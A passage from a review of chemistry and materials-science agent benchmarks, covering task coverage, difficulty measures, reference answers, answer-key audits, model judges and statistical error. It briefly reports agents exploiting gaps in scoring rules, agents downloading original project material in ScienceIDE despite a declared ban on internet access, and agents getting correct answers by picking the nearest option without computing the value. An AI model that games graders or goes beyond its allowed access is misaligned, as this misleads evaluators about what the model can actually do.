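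No formal critique of the Corral study seems to have been published. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science News that the study goes "a little bit beyond the classical idea of benchmark". *EvoSCM* (2026) cites Corral's finding on belief revision as a reason to give agents an explicit model of cause and effect that experiments can prove wrong.

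## What the benchmarks cover and what their difficulty levels measure

Corral's eight environments range from running simulations to identifying ions in a solution. Most suites cover far less, and each separates easy tasks from hard ones differently, so scores and difficulty levels are hard to compare across suites.

Three narrower suites cover work that the larger ones mostly leave out. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) introduced ChemCost, in which an agent calculates the cost of the chemicals for a small-scale reaction, per gram of product, from a frozen list of 230,775 supplier quotes. The best agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, came within 25% of the right cost in 50.6% of cases, compared with 66.9% for a human reference.

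SMDD-Bench, from Han and colleagues, has 502 drug-design problems of five types. Software that predicts binding and other properties grades most of the answers. GPT-5.4 solved 202 of the problems, but 196 of those only required improving an existing molecule. It solved 3 of the 137 problems that depend most on three-dimensional shape.

In MolDesignBench, from Jeong and colleagues, agents design new molecules or modify existing ones. Tasks have an average of 7.6 requirements, some of which the agent has to infer from a description of the project. GPT-5.4 did best, with success rates of 38% for new molecules and 43% for modified ones.

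### The suites side by side

The table runs roughly by date and counts only chemistry and materials tasks where a suite also covers other sciences.

| Suite | Published | Tasks | Stage of research | Interface | Source of tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow | 2023 | 14 | Design, synthesis planning | Typed functions | Expert chemists | Chemists, model judge |
| MatTools | May 2025 | 49 | Structure analysis | Python code | A library's unit tests | Fixed rules |
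| ChemToolBench | June 2025 | 200 in the usual test set | Look-ups, calculation | Typed functions | A language model, from tool calls | Call matching, model judge |
| AFMBench | 2025 | 100 | Measurement | Code that controls a microscope | Written for the suite | Pass or fail per run |
| SciSkillBench | December 2025 | 116 | Look-ups, structure analysis, simulation | Python code, web search | Written for the suite | Fixed rules |
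| SciAgentBench | February 2026 | 118 | Calculation, analysis | Typed functions, Python | Existing question sets | Fixed rules, model judge for text |
| Corral | April 2026 | 8 environments | Simulation, synthesis planning, measurement | Typed functions | Written for the suite | Final answers, labels on reasoning |
| MDGym | May 2026 | 169 | Simulation | Terminal | Altered examples and tutorials | Fixed rules |
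| ChemCost | May 2026 | 1,427 | Purchasing | Typed functions | Reaction databases, textbooks | Fixed rules |
| SMDD-Bench | May 2026 | 502 | Design | Python, prediction tools | A program, from known molecules | Fixed rules, prediction models |
| MDArena | August 2026 | 50 | Simulation | Terminal | Research projects | Checks on files |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | August 2026 | 7 | Varied | Terminal | Researchers' own work | Fixed rules |
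| Material Discovery Bench | 2026 | 1 open-ended task | Design, synthesis recipes | Submitted structures and recipes | Written for the suite | DFT checks, model judge |
| FrontierChallenge | 2026 | 87 of 97 released, including 16 in molecular dynamics | Simulation, analysis | Terminal | Scientific and engineering practice | Fixed rules, model judge |
| MatToolBench | September 2026 | 204 | Look-ups, structure analysis, measured data | Graphical programs, Python | Written for the suite | Mostly fixed rules |
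| ElectrolyteMD-Bench | September 2026 | 1 study | Simulation | Terminal | Written for the suite | Model judge, then experts |
| MolDesignBench | September 2026 | 2,000 | Design | Typed functions | A program, from property filters | Fixed rules |
| AISLE | 2026 | 4,079 experiments | Experiment | Automated equipment | Researchers at 13 laboratories | Measurements, safety limits |
| Crucible Bench | November 2026 | 1,078 | Design, synthesis planning, simulation, analysis | MCP tools | 18 published datasets | Fixed rules |
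| MatScope | November 2026 | 200, plus 20 projects | Interpretation, prediction | Text, some tools | Published studies | Scoring bands |

The number of tasks in a suite is a poor guide to how much evidence the suite provides. Nearly all of ChemCost's published agent scores appear to come from samples of 81 or 87 reactions rather than the full 1,427. If so, its two best agents, at 50.6% and 49.4%, differ by only one reaction.

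The counts also cannot be added up, because the suites overlap. Crucible Bench reuses tasks from SMDD-Bench and MDArena. Crucible Bench and ChemCost both draw on the Open Reaction Database and PaRoutes, a collection of patent routes, so an error in either source could affect both suites.

### What the suites test often

Database queries, structure analysis and standard simulations dominate the table. Simulation appears in seven of the 20 rows, and at least six of the suites use pymatgen. Convenience probably explains much of this, since free software runs in a container and usually returns output that code can check.

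The table doesn't show how researchers divide their time. Wu and colleagues surveyed 25 materials graduate students for MatToolBench and found that the programs used differed greatly between subfields. *FrontierChallenge* warns that the sizes of its domains reflect what its first release happened to contain. A laboratory that mostly interprets electron microscope images would learn little from either suite's average score across all tasks.

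### What they rarely test

None of the suites lets the agent choose its research question. FrontierChallenge deliberately excludes setting a research agenda. Material Discovery Bench specifies much less of the task, but it still sets the properties the material must have. The impossible requests in MolDesignBench come closest to testing whether an agent will challenge the task it was given.

Long campaigns are also rare. According to *MatOS* (2026), a paper on an agent system for materials studies, a single study often runs for days or longer. AISLE's experiments took about 11 minutes each, and Crucible's optimisation tasks return published yields immediately. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *CompMat-Bench* notes that repeating demanding simulations for every agent and every attempt can make testing impractical.

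Few benchmarks connect one stage of research to the next. Liu and colleagues compared Crucible with nine other suites and found that none covered more than two of Crucible's six domains. Their comparison is somewhat harsh, since it gives SciAgentBench no credit in any domain even though some SciAgentBench tasks involve reading mass spectra. But Crucible itself tests each stage separately. MatToolBench has eight tasks in which the agent passes files between programs. Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest model overall, tied for first place on these with three successes, which suggests that eight tasks are too few to rank models.

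No suite scores agents on making a compound, purifying it and confirming its identity. Agents mix liquids in AISLE and operate a microscope in AFMBench, while Crucible relies on simulators and old measurements. Liu and colleagues list one more suite, which has 32 tasks on planning robotic workflows for catalysis.

The gap is widest for solids and polymers. Crystal files are common in analysis tasks, but synthesis tasks mostly concern organic molecules. Only Material Discovery Bench's thin-film recipe tasks cover how to produce a new solid. Jeong and colleagues say MolDesignBench doesn't cover polymers or crystals. MDGym includes polymer simulations, but polymer synthesis appears to be missing from all 20 suites.

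### Five meanings of "hard"

Suppose a task asks for the density of liquid methanol at 25 °C and 1 bar. The agent has GROMACS and a suitable force field, but the question doesn't specify the box size, ensemble or run length. The table shows how this task would rate under the rules of four suites.

| What makes a task harder | Suite | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less instruction | SciSkillBench | Level 1, the harder of two | The question names no method |
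| More steps | SciAgentBench | Level 2 of 3 | A reference solution takes six steps |
| More processing of the output | MDGym | Easy | GROMACS reports the density |
| Fewer systems solve it | SciSkillBench's second measure | Simple | 20 of 28 configurations succeed |
| The author's judgement | FrontierChallenge | Hard | The author expects many agents to fix the volume by mistake |

Small changes to the task can change its rating in one benchmark but not in another. If the question names the constant-pressure ensemble and lists the stages of the simulation, the task drops to Level 0 in SciSkillBench but stays easy in MDGym. If a developer combines preparation and equilibration into one function, the reference solution might shrink to three steps, which would make the task Level 1 in SciAgentBench although the physics is the same. The tools in SciAgentGym range from single operations to composite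 ones like this. The numbering is also inconsistent, since Level 1 is the harder level in SciSkillBench and the easiest in SciAgentBench.

CompMat-Bench provides the best evidence that workflow length and guidance affect difficulty in different ways, because it varies both. Agents attempt its 94 tasks either singly or as part of longer workflows, with full or reduced guidance on the method. On single tasks with full guidance, agents based on nine models passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the tasks. Weaker agents did worse when the workflow was longer or the guidance was reduced, while stronger agents did worse only when both changed. A benchmark that varies only one of these could therefore miss a weakness in the best agents.

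The effect of more detailed instructions also depends on what information a benchmark leaves out. When Jeong and colleagues removed the project descriptions and stated every requirement as a number, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 19% to 35% for new molecules and from 25% to 38% for modified ones. In SciSkillBench, removing the function names lowered GPT-5's score by at most 10 points. The two effects aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but inferring an unstated requirement is plausibly harder than finding an unnamed function.

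A larger task isn't always harder. In ChemCost, accuracy fell as the number of reaction steps rose, from 42% for one step to 29% for two and 16% for three. Among single-step reactions, however, the number of chemicals made little difference, so difficulty levels based on it would have had almost no relation to the scores. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* suggests that a longer list of chemicals may help some agents by giving them a more complete recipe.

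A tight limit on tool use can also make a task hard. In one type of SMDD-Bench problem, the agent must replace the core of a molecule while keeping the way it binds to a protein, and it can check only eight candidates with Boltz-2, which also grades the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 of these 52 problems. Han and colleagues then graded the other molecules it had mentioned while working but never checked. If it had always submitted the best one, it would have solved 17. That figure relies on hindsight, since the agent had mentioned more than 2,600 molecules in total, but it suggests that a higher limit would raise the score considerably.

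Difficulty labels assigned by authors are the hardest to interpret, but they aren't arbitrary. All 13 configurations in FrontierChallenge passed a smaller share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones.

### How task sets age

MatTools shows how quickly a suite can stop being useful for comparing agents. In 2025, GPT-4o on its own got 18% of the properties right, and the best system got 55%. *MatOS* reports new results from October 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds:

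| Scaffold | Correct properties, of 138 | Complete problems, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| MatOS | 134 | 48 |
| Codex | 132 | 47 |
| Claude Code | 126 | 44 |

The scaffolds differed on only five problems, in each case because of how they represented a result. In one, Claude Code ran the right analysis but flattened a grouped list of crystal sites. Judging by the counts, all three scaffolds also failed the same remaining problem. They share a language model, so the cause could be a gap in its knowledge, but a fault in the task is just as plausible. Some of the improvement since 2025 could also come from models memorising the public unit tests.

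Some apparent progress comes from testing agents on different tasks. The MatOS team also ran the three scaffolds on 42 chemistry and materials cases from SciAgentGym, and each solved 24 or 25, up to 60%. GPT-5's 41% was for all 259 tasks in four sciences, so the difference isn't evidence that agents have improved.

Many builders try to delay saturation by keeping only tasks that current models fail, as SciAgentBench and Terminal-Bench-Science did in different ways. Suppose the best model solves 70 of 100 candidate tasks, and the builders keep the other 30. That model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If the next model solves the same 70 tasks and half of the other 30, the top score rises from 70% to 85% on the original pool, but from 0% to 50% on the benchmark.

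Selection therefore makes published scores go out of date sooner, because the suite contains only tasks on which newer models can improve. However, models take longer to approach the maximum score. A model that solves 95 of the original 100 tasks scores only 83% on the selected 30. Some of the early rise in scores may not require a better model, because a model that solves a task half the time can fail it by chance during selection and solve it on the next attempt.

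A held-out set addresses the separate problem that models may have seen the tasks or developers may have tuned their agents to them. Scale AI kept 500 tasks of its general tool-use benchmark private to prevent such overfitting, according to *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*. An agent that scores much higher on the public tasks than on comparable private ones has probably benefited from exposure. If models really improve, though, both scores rise and the private set saturates too.

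Detecting exposure also takes many tasks. FrontierChallenge has 97 public and 203 private tasks. If the two sets were equally hard and an agent's true pass rate were about 20% on both, chance alone could separate its scores by up to about 10 percentage points. Another drawback of a private set is that outsiders can't check its answers for mistakes.

Regular renewal is the only one of these measures that keeps a suite difficult as agents improve. SkillBuffBench adds tasks continuously, and new versions of Terminal-Bench-Science are planned. Scores from before and after each change can't be compared unless the developers rerun some older models or keep some tasks in both versions.

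Automatic generation makes new tasks easy to produce. SMDD-Bench uses a program to build most of its problems from known molecules, without an expert. A new snapshot of supplier prices would replace many of ChemCost's answers at once. Memorising the old costs would then no longer help an agent, but the reactions would be no harder to price.

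## How far reference answers and graders can be trusted

A program that generates new tasks must also generate their answers, so one mistake in it can spoil many tasks. Experts who write answers by hand make mistakes too. How much a score means therefore depends on where the reference answers came from and how the grader compares a submission with them.

Builders in chemistry and materials research use five kinds of reference.

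| Reference | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builders' own run of the program | MDGym's simulations | The builders choose an unsuitable setting, or one that the task doesn't mention |
| A more accurate theory | A CCSD(T) energy used to grade a DFT result | The better method has limits too, or describes a different electronic state |
| A published measurement | MatScope's alloy strengths | The value comes from a single sample, or someone copied it wrongly |
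| A check of constraints | Material Discovery Bench's property limits | The rules omit something, or rely on a prediction that is wrong |
| An expert rubric | FrontierChallenge's reports | The instructions leave out a requirement, or the judge misapplies one |

A reference value from the benchmark builders' own run is the easiest to reproduce, but it gives the least assurance of being physically right, even after an expert check like MDGym's. A measurement can also leave the right answer in dispute, as the A-Lab's X-ray patterns did. Constraints and rubrics accept more than one answer, so a synthesis doesn't have to match a single patent route, but scores then depend more on how the rules are worded. Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting gaps in scoring rules without doing better science.

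### Differences between programs and between methods

An agent may run a calculation in a different DFT program from the one used for the reference answer. If the results differ, fair grading requires determining whether the program or the method caused the difference.

*Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions* (Lejaeghere et al., 2012) introduced Δ, a measure of how much two programs' results differ. Each program computes a crystal's energy at a range of volumes, which gives a curve with its minimum at the crystal's equilibrium volume. Δ is the typical gap between the two curves, in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. In 2012, the program VASP differed from another program, WIEN2k, by 1.9 meV per atom, and GPAW differed from WIEN2k by 3.3.

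A broader comparison led by Lejaeghere in 2016 confirmed that widely used programs give essentially identical results for solids, according to *Density functional theory* (2022). *The PseudoDojo* (2017) puts the average Δ between the most reliable sets of calculations at about 0.3 to 0.5 meV.

Silicon shows how small that is. Near the minimum, the energy curve is roughly a parabola whose steepness depends on the bulk modulus *B*, the crystal's resistance to compression. If two programs' preferred volumes differ by δ*V*, then over volumes within 6% of the minimum

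Δ ≈ 0.035 × *B* × δ*V*.

For silicon, *B* is about 0.56 electronvolts (eV) per cubic ångström, so a Δ of 0.4 meV corresponds to a difference of 0.02 Å³ per atom. Each atom takes up about 20.5 Å³, so the two programs' densities would differ by 0.1%. The Materials Project's density for silicon, 2.28 g/cm³, is about 2% below the measured value. The method's error is therefore about twenty times the difference between good programs.

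A grader with a 1% tolerance can be fair to agents that use different programs, as long as the task specifies the functional. If the task leaves that choice open, the same tolerance may reject a sound answer.

Researchers established the agreement between programs for PBE, a common and fairly simple functional. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) cautions that the agreement may not extend to hybrid functionals, which include an extra term that programs approximate in different ways. In *Reproducibility of density functional approximations* (2023), Lehtola and Marques report finding incorrect formulas for many recent functionals while adding them to Libxc, a shared library. Two programs can therefore compute different energies for functionals with the same name.

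Reference values also depend on calculation settings. Lu, Li and Reimers (2025), in *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations*, found that band gaps vary with the automated workflow used to fill a database. They recommend computing a property on a structure optimised with the same procedure, using a sufficiently fine grid of sampling points. An agent that follows this advice may calculate a better band gap than the one in the database and still fail a test that uses the database value as its reference.

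### Excitation energies: why error needs coverage beside it

An average error can mislead even when the references are sound, as a harder type of calculation shows. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, asked an agent to compute excitation energies, the energies a molecule needs to reach excited states before its atoms move.

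Some excited states are mixtures of several arrangements of electrons, and methods that start from a single arrangement can fail on them. Multireference methods treat the mixture directly, but the user must also choose the active space (the electrons and orbitals that the program treats in full detail) and how many states to compute together. Afterwards, the user has to match the computed states to known ones. The calculation can converge normally on the wrong state.

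The agent used Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and ran the program ORCA. It received the structures of 84 molecules with 558 reference energies from QUEST, a database of excited states. Other researchers had computed the reference energies with the same type of method in another program, MOLPRO, so the error measures disagreement with their calculations, not with experiment.

Lee and Rondinelli tested the agent in September 2026 with the ORCA manual and a database of earlier studies, then again with a decision guide added. The guide's eight rules cover problems such as failed jobs, an active space that is too small, and convergence to the wrong state. The agent could overrule the guide if it gave a reason.

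In the table, coverage is the share of reference energies for which the agent found a clearly matching state. The error is the average over those states only, in eV.

| Type of excitation | References | Coverage, no guide | Error, no guide | Coverage, guide | Error, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One electron moves | 356 | 34.8% | 0.384 | 46.3% | 0.332 |
| Two electrons move | 30 | 0% | – | 46.7% | 0.488 |
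| Rydberg (an electron moves far out) | 124 | 4.8% | 0.116 | 46.0% | 0.308 |
| Transition-metal compounds | 48 | 18.8% | 0.393 | 20.8% | 0.429 |
| All | 558 | 24.9% | 0.373 | 44.1% | 0.339 |

On Rydberg states, the agent without the guide had an average error of 0.116 eV, the smallest in the table, but it found only 6 of the 124 states. With the guide, it found 57 and was far more useful, even though its average error nearly tripled.

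The overall fall in error, by contrast, overstates how much the guide improved accuracy. The agent found 109 of the same energies with and without the guide, and its average error on these was slightly lower without it (0.242 eV) than with it (0.268 eV). The published averages imply that its other 30 matches without the guide were off by about 0.85 eV on average, while the other 137 with the guide were off by about 0.40 eV. The guide helped the agent find more states, but there is no sign that it helped the agent compute the same states more accurately.

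Counting every missing energy as a failure combines the two in a single measure. The agent then got 117 of the 558 energies (21%) right to within 0.5 eV without the guide and 200 (36%) with it. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the agent ran 576 calculations with the guide, compared with 131 without the guide.

When the agent also had the published settings for each calculation, its average error fell to 0.023 eV, with a coverage of 67.7%. Lee and Rondinelli attribute most of the remaining error to a difference in how ORCA and MOLPRO weight states computed together. Differences between the programs therefore account for very little of the 0.339 eV error. Most of it comes from the agent's choices, although a choice that differs from the published one isn't necessarily worse.

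### PHREEQC-MCQ-200: what an average score hides

An agent can also run the right calculation and still give the wrong answer. PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of natural waters, including how they dissolve minerals. It always gives the same output for the same input, so a benchmark builder can check exactly what an agent computed.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, July 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions based on 21 simulation scenarios. A question might ask for the pH after a certain amount of acid is added. The agent has 24 steps to write an input file, run PHREEQC, read the report and save one of four letters as its answer. The wrong options are often so close to the right one that a simulation is needed to tell them apart.

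The table compares each model's answers without the simulator with those it gave as an agent. "Gained" counts questions that the model got right only with the simulator, and "lost" counts those it got right only without it.

| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Gained | Lost | Losses expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 104 | 10 | 12 |
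| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 97 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 110 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 77 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 62 | 32 | 36 |

The losses are weak evidence that the simulator made any of the models worse, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from them that tools also do harm, which average accuracy hides. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the models' unaided right answers were lucky guesses. In that case, the agent should later miss those questions about as often as any others. GPT-5.2 got 55 questions right unaided and missed 46% of all questions with the simulator, so it should miss about 25 of the 55. It missed 24, and the other models also come close to their expected numbers.

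Access to the PHREEQC simulator more clearly hurt Gemini 3 Flash. Its score fell from 38.5% without the simulator to 23.5% with it, mostly because the model used up its steps without giving an answer. When the software pasted PHREEQC's report into the model's context, the score rose to 47.0%.

Other models' scores also depended on how the agent received the report. In the tests in the table, the agent got a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 to 9.5 points higher when they got the report itself. In July, Zhang and colleagues thought that weaker models had trouble navigating the report.

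In October, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) reran all 11,007 simulations from the agents' logged runs and found a different cause, which they report in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*. They checked whether each agent had computed the right value, whether it had seen that value and whether it had then chosen it. The GPT models often did not open the report and instead read a second file that they had PHREEQC write, which gives the same value with more digits.

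In one case, the report gives a pH of 2.751 and the second file gives 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the second value instead of rounding it and chose 2.750, a wrong option. Telling the agents how to round didn't help, but GPT-5.4 rose from 73.4% to 81.6% when they were told to answer from the report. GPT-5.4 had skipped the report in 42% of its runs. This problem didn't show in its average score because GPT-5.4 also computed the right value more often when it had the table of contents.

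A difference of 0.001 in pH has little practical importance, so part of the loss comes from how closely the options are spaced. When Zhang and colleagues counted truncated answers as correct, the table of contents lowered GPT-5.2's score by 2.8 points instead of 8.4, but most of the loss for GPT-5.1 remained.

The same check also found correct answers that the agents' work didn't support. Depending on the agent and the setup, 5% to 31% of correct numerical answers came from runs in which the agent never obtained the right value. In most of these runs, the agent had computed a different value and picked the nearest option.

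### Audits of answer keys

Zhang and colleagues also reran the simulations behind all 200 questions and judged 42 defective. Only one simply had the wrong option marked as correct. Nine lacked units, and three were missing the question itself. In 17, the answer depended on numerical settings such as the step size, so it could change even if the program and the chemistry stayed the same.

Removing the defective questions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 84.0% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 54.0% to 57.0%, without changing the order of the models. Sonnet's two scores imply that it answered 23 of the 42 defective questions correctly, so a model can sometimes give the intended answer to a defective question.

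An experienced PHREEQC user then answered 75 of the remaining questions and got 60 right. On 13 others, the user's result matched none of the options, or the question seemed to lack information. Sonnet got 68 right, but it had to choose an option every time, so it could have guessed some correctly. The user's trouble suggests that some of these questions are still hard to interpret, even though their answers are reproducible.

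#### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dispute over an answer key concerns a test of knowledge rather than tool use. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very difficult questions from experts in many fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a review by FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents. Using human reviewers and an AI system, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer.

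The organisers replied with their own check, which found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a procedure closer to FutureHouse's. The rate depends on how reviewers settle disagreements, and a conflicting paper doesn't prove that the exam's answer is wrong. But even 18% is high for a test whose top scores people use to compare models.

The exam's builders kept questions that models failed, which raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. It fails the 5 bad questions and 19 good ones. If the builders keep only these 24, the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. The same can happen in any suite that selects tasks by their difficulty for current models.

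*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions corrected only the explanation, not the answer. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the reviewers could see models' answers while they checked and repaired the questions.

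#### Agent tasks

An agent task can go wrong in more ways than a question, because its instructions, data, reference solution and grader all have to agree. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for contradictions between these parts. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that includes materials science, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. One task asks for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, but its grader searches the list for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Nine experts had reviewed the benchmark without noticing this mismatch.

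*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit of 168 benchmarks. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The rate was the same for the science benchmarks alone. Reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the full confirmation rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of the tasks would have a major problem that the auditor described correctly, and other tasks could have major problems that it missed.

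Reading the task files isn't always enough. *ScienceIDE* (2026) describes a set of tasks built from scientific software. The task developers had declared that agents would have no internet access, but 19 scripts had changed that setting before the runs. The developers later found 21 runs in which agents had downloaded material from the original projects, 13 of which had counted as solved. These 21 are a tiny share of the 5,314 runs, but the developers found them only by inspecting the trajectories.

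These audits covered few of the chemistry and materials suites that test tool use. The error rates they found show how common defects are, but can't be used to correct a score on Crucible Bench or FrontierChallenge.

### Model judges compared with experts

There are few direct measurements of how well model judges agree with experts on scientific work. Wang and colleagues cite more than 80% agreement between strong model judges and people, but that figure is for open-ended chat. ChemCrow's judge, which had no reference answer, preferred the answers that chemists marked lower. That is still a reason to be cautious about judges without reference answers, although ChemCrow used a 2023 model.

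The audits provide some newer evidence, because finding a flaw in a scientific task is similar to finding one in a submission. Experts confirmed 73% of the major problems that a model reported, but this rate doesn't account for problems the model missed. Tu and colleagues measured missed problems on 50 bioinformatics tasks, in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best model identified 13 of them, and five models together identified 20.

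Experts also missed problems. In one of these tasks, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this, but the expert reviewers had not. A model that disagrees with an expert is therefore not always wrong.

A single agreement rate can also hide a large error in the score. Suppose an agent's work is good enough on 10% of tasks, and a judge makes the right decision 90% of the time on both good and bad work. The judge passes 9 of every 10 good submissions, but also 9 of every 90 bad ones. The published pass rate is then 18%, almost twice the true rate. In general,

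observed pass rate = *p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*,

where *p* is the true rate, *r* is the share of good work that the judge rejects and *a* is the share of bad work that it accepts. A builder who has experts grade a sample can estimate *r* and *a* and correct the score. Under FrontierChallenge's all-or-nothing scoring, *r* is especially important.

### Wrong references and small samples

Wrong reference answers limit how high a score can go. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong and a perfect agent never matches them, it scores 95%. An agent that is right 20% of the time loses only one point and scores 19%. Errors in the answer key therefore matter most when agents score near the maximum. In this example, a model that scores above 95% may have learned some of the wrong answers.

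Chance matters more on hard suites. The two leading agents on FrontierChallenge each passed 20 of 97 tasks, or 20.6%. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.206 × 0.794 / 97) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,570 tasks. More tasks don't reduce the effect of wrong references, however, if the new ones contain errors at the same rate.

The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. In PHREEQC-MCQ-200, many questions share a scenario, so an agent that misunderstands a scenario may get every question about it wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the table of contents lowered GPT-5.2's score by 7.9 points. The 95% interval for the loss was 0.9 to 14.9 points when they treated the questions as independent. Resampling whole scenarios widened it to between a loss of 16.2 points and a gain of 1.0, so they could no longer rule out zero effect.

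Repeating each task reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't make up for having few tasks. Comparing two conditions from the same starting point is more efficient. Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation, then continued each run both with the full report and with the table of contents. The estimated loss was 9.4 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 14.5, which was narrow enough to exclude zero.

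### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a task with several defensible answers is to accept all of them. For a DFT task, the builders could store a reference for each common functional, have the agent state which one it used, and compare its result with that reference only. For simple functionals, DFT programs agree closely enough that the builders wouldn't need a separate reference for each program. Tying the answer to the stated method is important because four references spaced 2% apart, each with a tolerance of 1% either way, would otherwise accept anything within a range of 8%.

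This works less well for synthesis routes, because nobody can list every workable one. If the reference answers included known alternatives to the patent route, fewer good routes would be marked wrong, but a chemist would still have to judge any new route.

Tolerances are easier to defend when they are based on the spread of results from several experts who do the task independently, because that spread shows how closely an agent could reasonably be expected to match the reference. Lee and Rondinelli's replication gives a rough idea of how close that is for excitation energies. In 56 cases the agent used the published settings but kept ORCA's default weighting of states, which was different, and its average error was 0.045 eV. With a tolerance of 0.02 eV, many of these calculations would probably fail because of that default.

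The experts should start from the same instructions as the agent, not from the builders' input files, or they will repeat the builders' mistakes. The time this takes depends on the tool. The PHREEQC user needed about four and a half hours for 75 questions, so five experts could each answer all 200 in about 60 hours of combined work. Repeating long molecular dynamics simulations would take far longer, and builders may only be able to do it for a sample of the questions.

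Checks on intermediate results can separate a bad simulation from a copying error. Zhang and colleagues used automatic labels, assigned without a model judge, that agreed with manual ones in 52 of 58 runs. Their exact method needs a program that always gives the same output, but simpler checks would work for other programs. In the example of water in a box of fixed size, a grader could catch the mistake by checking whether the volume changed during the run, even if the final density fell within the tolerance.

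Checks on an agent's intermediate steps can be unfair if they require a particular method, as ChemToolBench does by matching tool calls. Checking only that the agent computed the right value at some point lets it choose its own method. Benchmark builders could also add "none of these" to multiple-choice questions, so that an agent whose simulation matches no option isn't rewarded for picking the nearest.

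Rerunning the answer key is cheaper than any of these and should come first, since it can reveal defects before anyone tests an agent. An audit by language models also costs little. Tu and colleagues paid less than $15 for five models to examine 50 tasks. The models produced 383 findings, but many were duplicates or minor, so experts still had to decide which were real.
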